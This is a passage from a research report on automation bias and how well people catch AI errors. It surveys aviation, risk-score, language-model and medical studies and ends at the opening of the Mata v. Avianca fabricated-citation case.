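Psychologists measured how well people check machines long before language models existed. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave people a simulated flight task, with or without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and people who flew without it outperformed those who had it. The volunteers were 80 students, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000).

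This research separates commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, from omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. A doctor who accepts an invented allergy in an AI summary makes a commission error, and one who doesn't notice that the summary leaves out a real allergy makes an omission error. A related NASA-funded report, *Automation*, compared people's responses to the same events with and without the aid, and concluded that having the aid caused the omission errors. But the aid modestly improved performance on the events it handled correctly, so its overall value depends on how often it fails and how serious each failure is.

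Professional pilots made both kinds of error too. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tried to make some pilots feel more accountable during simulated flights, but this had no significant effect on performance. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. That may only mean that careful pilots tend to feel accountable, so it is weak evidence that a hospital could improve checking by telling nurses they will answer for mistakes. Pilots were also likely to "remember" confirming signals that had never appeared, which is a reason not to rely on reviewers' own accounts of what they checked.

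In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey argue that these errors occur because people monitor an automated system less well when other tasks compete for their attention. They report that the problem affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice or training doesn't solve it.

The rarity of errors is another difficulty. People searching for something, such as a weapon in X-rayed luggage, miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. This is the low-prevalence effect, best known from the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe's work on visual search. Someone who has found nothing in the last 200 bags tends to stop looking sooner and to need more evidence to conclude that a weapon is there. A reviewer whose AI system is nearly always right is in a similar position. If the effect also applies to reading text, reviewers will tend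 to catch a smaller share of errors as models improve. In Anthropic's experiment, most testers approved a dangerous command after seeing many ordinary requests, but they may also have been tired, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of rarity.

### Risk scores for defendants and borrowers

Risk scores are convenient for experiments because researchers can compare each prediction with what later happened. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, used records of felony defendants whom American courts had released before trial. They trained a model to use five facts about a defendant, such as age and number of previous arrests, to predict whether the defendant would be arrested again or miss a court date. It was about as accurate as scores courts already used. Then 554 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, each read 25 defendants' profiles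 and estimated the same risk. Some, chosen at random, also saw the model's score.

Each estimate earned 1 − (p − o)² points, where p is the predicted probability and o is 1 if the defendant broke the terms of release and 0 if not. Someone who put the risk at 30 per cent earned 0.91 points if the defendant complied and 0.51 if not. An estimate of 50 per cent earned 0.75 in either case.

*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* describes a second pair of experiments, which Green and Chen ran in March 2019. In one, 1,156 people assessed defendants, and in the other, 732 people estimated how likely borrowers were to default, using records from the online lender Lending Club.

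| Average points per estimate | Person alone | Person who saw the score | Score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants, first experiment | 0.756 | 0.786 | 0.807 |
| Defendants, second experiment | 0.750 | 0.774 | 0.803 |
| Borrowers | 0.757 | 0.802 | 0.823 |

In all three cases, people did better with the score than without it, but they would have done even better by copying it. In the first experiment, 24 per cent of participants who saw the score did better than it and 64 per cent did worse. The share of people wrongly rated as likely to break the terms was 17.7 per cent when participants judged without the score, 14.8 per cent when they saw it, and 10.1 per cent when the score was used alone.

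The differences look small partly because the task is hard. In the second experiment, 32 per cent of the defendants broke the terms of release. A participant who answered "30 per cent" for every defendant would have earned about 0.78, slightly more than the average participant who saw the score. Much of the score's benefit may have come from keeping people from extreme guesses.

The participants were also poor judges of accuracy. In the first experiment, more confident people tended to do worse, and people's opinion of the score's accuracy was not significantly related to its actual accuracy on their cases. In the second, people couldn't reliably judge the score's accuracy under any of the five ways of presenting it, even when they learned the outcome after each case. This seriously weakens the idea that a reviewer will know when to overrule the machine.

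Seeing the score also introduced a racial disparity. When the score was higher than the unaided group's average estimate, people moved 68 per cent of the way towards it for Black defendants and 54 per cent for white defendants. This raised the estimated risk by 7.7 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.4 for white defendants. People also went above the score in 30 per cent of estimates for Black defendants, compared with 22 per cent for white defendants. Green and Chen traced those upward adjustments to facts such as previous arrests, which were more common among the Black defendants. The score already reflected these facts, so participants were in effect counting them twice.

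In the second experiment, people who saw only the score moved 50 per cent of the way up for Black defendants and 12 per cent for white ones. The loan records didn't include race, so nobody could run the same test for borrowers. *Do I Look Like a Criminal?* (2020) calls the evidence on race from such experiments mixed, because Dressel and Farid found that a defendant's race did not influence people's judgements. But both findings could be right, because Dressel and Farid compared people's accuracy with an algorithm's, whereas Green and Chen measured how people responded to a score.

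Even an accurate risk score can change a decision in ways its designers didn't intend. A judge deciding on release must weigh risk against the defendant's liberty, and a government lender must weigh the risk of default against the aim of helping people on low incomes. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, asked 2,140 members of the public to make simulated decisions of both kinds. They measured how risky participants thought each case was, then compared decisions at the same level of perceived risk.

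People who saw a score made more accurate predictions but also gave risk more weight. In the loan task, they became more cautious at every level of perceived risk, which reduced government aid by 8.3 per cent. In the pretrial task, they became more sensitive to increases in risk, and the racial disparity in detention grew by 1.9 per cent. A reviewer who checked every score and found them all correct could therefore still apply a stricter policy than the legislature chose, and neither the detection rate nor the false rejection rate would measure this change.

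### How a pair can beat the person and lose to the machine

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, tested whether this pattern is general. They combined 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. Many experiments had several conditions, which brought the total to 370 results.

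To compare different tasks, they used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two groups' average performance, divided by the typical spread of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. A negative number means the human–AI pair did worse.

| The pair compared with | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
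| The better of the two, when that was the person | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, when that was the AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The better of the two, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, in creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the pair did worse than the better of the two working alone. Pairs beat both the person alone and the AI alone when the person was the stronger of the two, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. They did worst in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options. The finding for creation tasks, such as writing, is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance. Most of the human review covered in this report, such as approving a loan or accepting a diagnosis, is closer to a decision task.

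In one set of experiments in the analysis, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time on each task. People asked to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. People asked to classify pictures of birds were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. To reach 90 per cent, they must have corrected at least 63 per cent of the AI's errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

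Some arithmetic shows why the hotel result is possible. When there are only two possible answers, rejecting the AI's answer means giving the other one. Using the same symbols as before (e for the AI's error rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false rejection rate), the pair's accuracy is:

(1−e)(1−f) + e·d

The pair beats the AI alone only if e·d is greater than (1−e)·f, that is, only if people fix more wrong answers than they reject right ones. For the hotel reviews, where e is 27 per cent, the detection rate (d) has to be at least 2.7 times the false rejection rate (f). A reviewer who caught 30 per cent of the errors but rejected 17 per cent of the correct answers would lower accuracy to about 69 per cent, which matches the actual result. That is still far above the 55 per cent accuracy of someone working alone.

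The required ratio rises steeply as AI improves. At an error rate of 5 per cent, the detection rate must be 19 times the false rejection rate, and at 1 per cent it must be 99 times. Hardly anyone could manage that by judgement alone. However, this applies only when the reviewer's own answer replaces the AI's. If a lawyer rejects a correct citation and a colleague then looks it up, the false rejection delays the work but does not make it less accurate. Organisations that use very accurate systems therefore have good reason to seek more evidence when a reviewer rejects an output, rather than treat the rejection as final.

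The average also has limits as a measure of human review. Results varied enormously between experiments, and the average covers only the outcomes researchers measured, which excludes things such as a patient's right to an explanation. An organisation may not know in advance whether its staff or its AI is better at a task, and sometimes it can't legally use the AI alone. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person received the AI's advice and then made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance, and their average result was positive but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

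### Experiments with language models

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, but the pattern has so far held for generative AI, which includes language models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that finds new experiments and updates the analysis. By 26 October 2026 it covered 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with generative AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.35).

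The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few researchers tested the AI by itself. Without an AI-only group, researchers can't tell whether the person added anything. The agents may also have misread some papers, and people audited only 30 papers at each stage. But the new analysis shares almost no studies with the 2024 one and reached similar results, so extraction errors are unlikely to explain the overall pattern.

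Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments on how people judge a language model's answers, reported in *Confirmation bias*. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. The researchers suspected that people who know a model is usually right will start out believing its answer and then look for reasons to agree.

In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions, one on contract law, one on evidence law, one on medicine and one on Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants gave a first answer, discussed the question with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, and then answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was wrong for exactly one of each person's four questions.

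People were right 55 per cent of the time before the conversation and 71 per cent afterwards, but the model alone was right 75 per cent of the time. Participants ended with the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions that the model got wrong, a detection rate of about 38 per cent, which is lower than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They ended with the wrong answer on some of the questions that the model got right, a false rejection rate of roughly 18 per cent. Because the model got one answer in four wrong, the detection rate had to be more than three times the false rejection rate for people to improve on the model, but it was only about twice as high.

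The 38 per cent figure overstates how well reviewers caught errors. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation and argued for it. In 40, the participant found the error by drawing out contradictions or piecing together the model's answers to different questions. Those 40 cases make up only about a fifth of all the model's errors. This method also depends on inconsistencies in the model's answers, so it may work less well on newer models that make consistent mistakes.

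The second experiment gave participants the time and sources that the earlier participants may have lacked. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, paying at least $17.50 per question. For each question, they read an answer by GPT-4, which they knew was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and then spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI. One group also received research suggestions from GPT-4.

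The group with suggestions was right 73 per cent of the time and the other group 74 per cent. GPT-4's answers were right 75 per cent of the time, so participants would have done at least as well by accepting every answer without doing any research. After researching, both groups became more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones. This is worrying for any organisation that uses a reviewer's confidence as a sign that the output is safe.

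An earlier study by Bowman and colleagues in 2022 was more encouraging, with people working with a language model beating both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, participants did worse when they had longer conversations with the model. Much of the success could have come from people answering the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's. This works only while people know things that the model doesn't, so the advantage should shrink as models improve.

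### Do the results apply to professionals?

Most of these participants were not experts, and they had little reason to care about the outcome. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, argue that this accounts for much of the automation bias in the literature. They reviewed studies of AI systems that explain their recommendations, and found nine with evidence of automation bias and four without. (Their breakdown of the nine adds up to ten, so they may have counted one study twice.)

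All four studies that found no automation bias tested experts on tasks that matched their work. Many of the others tested Mechanical Turk workers, who earn more by working fast, on tasks such as predicting whether someone would reoffend. Two tested people with relevant expertise but on unfamiliar tasks, such as labelling medical articles by topic. The studies that did find automation bias in experts on realistic tasks had much weaker evidence. In the 2026 meta-analysis, crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did, which is consistent with part of this pattern.

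Thirteen studies are too few to settle the matter, though. The experts and crowdworkers differed in knowledge, motivation and task, so the comparison can't show which of these caused the difference in their results. Many of the studies that found automation bias asked people to predict the future, which is harder than checking a fact about the present. A study that found no bias may have been too small to detect it.

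Green and Chen, by contrast, argue that although their participants were not judges or loan officers, judges show many of the same cognitive biases as other people. Finance professionals are even more prone than the public to some effects, such as fear of losses. In an experiment by other researchers, 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions, and seeing a risk assessment made them more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a wealthier one. Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that experts are also affected supports Green and Chen's argument.

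Both sides may be partly right. A reviewer improves on the AI when the reviewer has information the AI lacks or is better at the task, as people were with the birds. A solicitor checking a contract in their own specialism is much more likely to meet one of those conditions than a freelancer checking a question on surgery. This supports Microsoft's requirement that Magentic-UI's users be able to judge outputs independently. But a professional title isn't enough, since current models outperform many of the people whose job is to check them on some tasks.

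Errors can also be harder to catch at work than in an experiment. Recchia's freelancers had 20 minutes for each question, while the nurse with 200 triage recommendations has less than two and a half minutes for each. One in four of the AI answers the freelancers saw was wrong, so they had good reason to stay alert. At an error rate of 1 per cent, a reviewer might see a hundred good outputs before a bad one. Professionals probably catch more errors than crowdworkers under the same conditions, but a tired professional using a very accurate system might catch fewer than these experiments suggest.

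An experiment could settle this by having professionals do their normal work, with errors as rare as they are in practice. It would be expensive because, at an error rate of 1 per cent, people would have to review about 5,000 outputs with known answers to encounter 50 errors, compared with 200 at the rate Recchia and colleagues used.

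## How has human review fared in medicine?

Medical research comes closer to that experiment, because its participants are mostly professionals doing their own kind of work. Doctors missed many of the errors that researchers planted in AI advice. But care mostly improved or stayed about the same when health services introduced AI into working clinics and screening programmes. Both can be true because a doctor who is bad at catching AI errors can still do better with AI if the errors are rare.

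### Radiologists who saw wrong suggestions

For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard code that describes findings and helps doctors decide what to do next. The researchers chose a suggested category for each mammogram, which the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

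| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), and still got fewer than half the images right when the suggestion was wrong. They also sometimes overruled correct suggestions, getting about 18 per cent of those images wrong. If these rates apply to the 40 test images, the very experienced radiologists were right about 71 per cent of the time and the inexperienced ones about 62 per cent. Either group would have scored 70 per cent by copying every suggestion.

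In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) points out that real systems err far less often than 12 times in 40, and that no patient depended on the answers. The radiologists also saw a suggestion with every image, so the experiment can't show how they would have done without one.

Two smaller studies did compare the same readers with and without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, on 20 brain scans. On some scans, the software wrongly marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. This result is more encouraging about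 expertise than the mammogram study, but it rests on only 30 readings per group.

The other study, which Sánchez describes, tracked the eye movements of ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) as they read 60 examinations. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 39 per cent, compared with 71 per cent when they read the same cases unaided. The researchers deliberately included unusually many AI errors, so the size of the drop may not apply to ordinary screening. But these are clear omission errors, because the readers could find most of these cancers unaided and the lack of a mark seems to have reassured them. An audit of only the marks that radiologists accepted would miss these errors.

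### Doctors with a language model

Training in the weaknesses of AI may not be enough to protect doctors from its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). The researchers put deliberate errors in three of the six recommendations for a randomly chosen half of the doctors.

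Doctors offered error-free ChatGPT advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. The adjusted gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases with error-free advice and 76.1 per cent with flawed advice. These averages presumably understate the effect of reading a wrong recommendation. Half the recommendations in the flawed group were sound, and only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

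The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped. It also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors would have been better off ignoring ChatGPT.

A 2026 trial with a similar design, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a warning system. In it, 72 AI-trained doctors assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained errors in three cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. The ratings averaged the results of three language models from different families. Doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The lights showed doctors where to concentrate, which is valuable when time is short, but they would be little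 help with a mistake that all the models share.

A model's citations can make its errors harder to catch. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, a 2026 study, reports that 46 doctors answered 70.8 per cent of questions correctly alone and 82.6 per cent with a language model. When doctors disagreed with the model and none of its cited sources appeared to support its answer, they adopted correct advice 34 per cent of the time and resisted wrong advice 92 per cent. When at least one source appeared to support the answer, they adopted correct advice 77 per cent of the time but resisted wrong advice only 35 per cent.

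The doctors themselves rated whether a source was supportive, so those already inclined to accept an answer may have rated its sources more favorably. Even so, the result raises doubts about the FDA's exemption, which relies on doctors being able to review the basis for a recommendation. A genuine source can appear to support a wrong answer, for instance if it concerns a different kind of patient.

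Doctors can also fail to benefit from a model that outperforms them. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors worked through complex written cases. The median score was 76 per cent for doctors with GPT-4 and 74 per cent for those with only conventional resources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The trial didn't test why the doctors gained so little.

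Later trials were more favourable to AI assistance. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that, in a second trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors made better decisions about patients' care with GPT-4 but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw the AI's opinion before or after forming their own. Doctors working with AI did not reliably beat the AI alone in either trial, which fits Vaccaro and colleagues' wider finding. But the trials used written cases, which favour the model because someone has already examined the patient and chosen which facts to record.

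### Breast screening in Sweden

The largest success comes from the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to standard or AI-supported breast screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI-supported group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and, for higher-risk examinations, marks on suspicious areas. They still decided which women to call back for further tests.

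Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Their main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The table also includes the number of cancers found at screening, from an earlier analysis that Sánchez summarises.

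| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also had 44 per cent less reading to do. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced the results with the words "Fewer missed cancer cases", because there were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. That difference could be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers to 18 per cent more. The trial was meant to rule out an increase of 20 per cent or more, and it narrowly did.

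The better evidence of benefit is that more cancers were found without an increase in false alarms. Some of the extra cancers might never have harmed the women, and the trial did not measure this or deaths from breast cancer. However, sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for in situ ones, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, so the extra detections weren't just very early disease.

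MASAI is good evidence for the whole workflow, but it doesn't show that radiologists catch the software's mistakes. No group had its mammograms read by AI alone, and the trial included no planted errors. Most women in the AI group received less human review, because one radiologist read their mammograms instead of two. If the software gave a cancer a low score, a single radiologist had to find it despite seeing that reassuring score. This may have harmed some women, but the overall results suggest that more women benefited.

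*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result, and the AI acted as a third reader. If its risk score passed a set threshold, the case went to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This did better than conventional double reading. The software couldn't influence the first two readings, but the method saved no reading time because two radiologists still read every examination.

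Lund University says many Swedish regions have started using AI-supported screening. They can be fairly confident of matching the MASAI trial's results if they keep its workflow, but the trial tested only one AI system in one country.

### A second check in Kenyan clinics

At Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, a tool called AI Consult reviews clinicians' work. Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a year's internship but is not a doctor. As the officer types up a visit, the tool uses GPT-4o to check the notes, tests, diagnosis and treatment. A green tick means the tool found no problems, and a yellow bell marks advice that the officer can ignore. A red alert marks a warning that the officer must read and acknowledge before going on, but the officer still makes every decision.

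Njeri, one of the officers, told Michigan Public (2026) about a baby whose heart made a whooshing sound. She said the tool helped her recognise a possible heart defect that she would have missed "on any other day". A specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool. Independent doctors who read the records found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors in the AI group, or about one fewer visit with a diagnostic error for every 18 visits. In the AI group, 3.8 per cent of patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers worked for Penda, OpenAI and the county government, so independent confirmation was important.

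The tool's design mattered a great deal. In the first version, officers had to click a button to get advice. They used it in only about 60 per cent of visits and often ignored correct suggestions. Penda then made the checks automatic. It tried running them as the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then officers had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Penda also relaxed the threshold for alerts about incomplete medical histories, because too many warnings would have taught officers to ignore them. The benefits grew after Penda began actively encouraging officers to use the tool.

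Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, then ran a randomised trial to test whether patients did better with the tool. They randomly gave it to 52 of Penda's officers and left 51 without it. The officers saw 9,691 enrolled patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the other group. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. The trial therefore rules out a large benefit but not a small one. Reviewers attributed no harm to the tool, though the trial was too small to detect rare harms.

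Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan in the notes of officers who had the tool. Some of that improvement may reflect fuller notes rather than better care, since a tool that prompts people to record more can make the same visit look better.

The trial also examined how officers handled 1,000 red alerts. Experts rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 alerts, neutral in 40, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts thought the officer's response was justified in only 284 cases. Because so few alerts were unsafe, most of the unjustified responses must have been to advice that was at least acceptable, which means the officers' main problem was relying on the AI too little. Agweyu and colleagues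 acknowledge that uneven use of the tool may have weakened its effect on patients.

### Do doctors lose the skill to check?

Penda's officers seem to have learned from the alerts. During the first study, the share of AI-group visits in which the initial check produced a red alert fell from 45 to 35 per cent. Research on colonoscopy raises the possibility that people instead lose skill when they work with AI.

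During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Software can highlight possible growths on the screen as the doctor works. Sánchez reports a randomised trial of 685 patients in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8 per cent of patients with the software and 40.4 per cent without it.

In a study published in 2025, Budzyń and colleagues examined how doctors who had worked with such software performed without it. They looked at 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres had performed without AI. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before the centres introduced the software and in 22.4 per cent in the three months afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

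The study was not randomised, so Sánchez treats it as an early signal. The patients may have differed between the two periods, especially if doctors chose which ones to examine with the software. Seasonal changes or a wider trend could also have contributed. Three months is too short to show whether any loss of skill would last, or whether doctors were just less attentive on days without AI.

There is also a little evidence that learning with AI can improve doctors' skills. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees who had learned with AI went on to perform better colonoscopies. But they studied only six people, and trainees may respond differently from experienced doctors. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* notes that evidence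 on both learning and loss of skill is still scarce.

If the Polish result holds up, human review gets weaker as doctors use the software, because a doctor who becomes worse at finding growths unaided will also become worse at noticing the ones the software misses. A hospital that measured its doctors' detection rate when it introduced the software could not assume the same rate two years later.

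### When members of the public do the checking

Lay users have a harder job than doctors, because they must decide what to tell the model as well as whether to believe it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 UK adults written medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to name relevant conditions and choose one of five courses of action, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three chatbots or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

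The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Named a relevant condition in conversation with a user | Chose the right action, given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

People who used these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2 per cent. They were no better than the control group at choosing an action and significantly worse at naming conditions.

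Some of the accuracy was lost before the model gave any advice. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user left important information out of the first message. Users added more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16.

Users also lost accuracy when they chose which suggestions to believe. The chatbots suggested about 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34 per cent were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7 per cent were correct, so users did little better than if they had picked suggestions at random. Some steered a conversation away from a mistake, but most had little to check the advice against.

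Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One chatbot reply advised lying down in a dark room, and the other correctly advised emergency care. The first user had no way of knowing that a slightly different message would have produced the opposite advice.

Telling lay users to check outputs therefore gives most of them a task they can't do. They can look for a reliable source, but they may not know which symptom matters or which condition to look up. More specific instructions, such as a list of symptoms that always need urgent care, would probably help more. Follow-up questions like Copilot Health's may also help.

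The three models are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. Participants were also acting out a scenario, and people may describe their own pain more fully than a stranger's. But higher benchmark scores wouldn't be enough to show that newer models help people more, because scores on medical exam questions were largely unrelated to how well participants did with the models. Simulated patients did better than the real participants, and their results were only weakly related to those of real people. Bean and colleagues recommend that developers test health chatbots with real users before releasing them.

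### Notes, alarms and legal claims

Language models can also draft a clinical note for a clinician to edit and sign. Agweyu and colleagues cite a 2025 pilot trial in Japan in which this method produced better documentation than clinicians wrote alone, with no loss of accuracy or efficiency.

To measure how often clinicians catch errors in draft notes, researchers would need to compare both the draft and the signed note with a recording of the visit. Without the recording, they couldn't tell an invented symptom that the clinician overlooked from a real one. They can't infer the rate from an improvement in the finished note. Counting edits wouldn't work either, because many edits only change the style.

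Reviewers who see one patient at a time cannot detect some faults. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that a later study of 38,455 hospital stays found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alarms were false. A nurse could recognise a single false alarm, but judging the model's overall performance required the records of thousands of patients. Gaube and colleagues assign that broader review to a safety officer.

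In a September 2026 article cited by Sánchez, Sokol reports that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has received its first claims that identify AI as a possible factor. The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, has received referrals about their misuse of AI. These cases can't show how often review fails, because many patients will never learn that AI was used in their care.

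### What separates the successes from the failures

In MASAI, the software directed radiologists' attention to the riskiest images. At Penda, it checked decisions that a trained person had already made. Neither relied mainly on a person to catch the AI's mistakes. If Penda's software wrongly showed a green tick, the patient usually got the care they would have received anyway, unless the officer had become less careful because of it.

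The AI in the successful programmes also seems to have been wrong much less often than in the experiments, where researchers planted errors in 30 to 50 per cent of the advice. This may explain much of the difference in results. The very experienced radiologists in the mammogram study were right 82.3 per cent of the time with good suggestions and 45.5 per cent with bad ones. If only 2 per cent of the suggestions had been bad, they would have been right almost 82 per cent of the time overall, even with the same automation bias.

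Sánchez suggests that the type of task matters too. A radiologist can look at a marked spot on an image and judge it quickly, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly. Marks on brain scans still misled inexperienced readers.

The evidence is mixed on whether human review succeeds because people are asked to form their own view before seeing the AI's, a popular explanation. Penda's workflow fits it, but MASAI's radiologists could see the AI's score as they read, and doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial improved whether they or the AI gave an opinion first.

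MASAI and Penda differed more clearly from the Oxford study in that they tested people and software together, on real patients, against the care those patients would otherwise have received. Penda used early results to change the timing and number of alerts. The Oxford participants had accurate models but no such support, and they lacked the medical knowledge of radiologists and clinical officers.

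## How has human review fared in courts and law firms?

Lawyers have some advantages over doctors in reviewing AI outputs. They can confirm in minutes whether a court decision exists, their opponents have a reason to look for mistakes, and courts held them responsible for their filings long before language models existed. Yet some lawyers still cite nonexistent decisions generated by AI.

### Mata v. Avianca

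The problem became famous through an injury claim against the airline Avianca in a federal court in Manhattan. When Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim, the injured man's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to research a reply. Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed and filed the papers. At least six of the court decisions they cited didn't exist. LoDuca did not meaningfully verify the cited decisions, according to Midpage's summary of the case, *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*.

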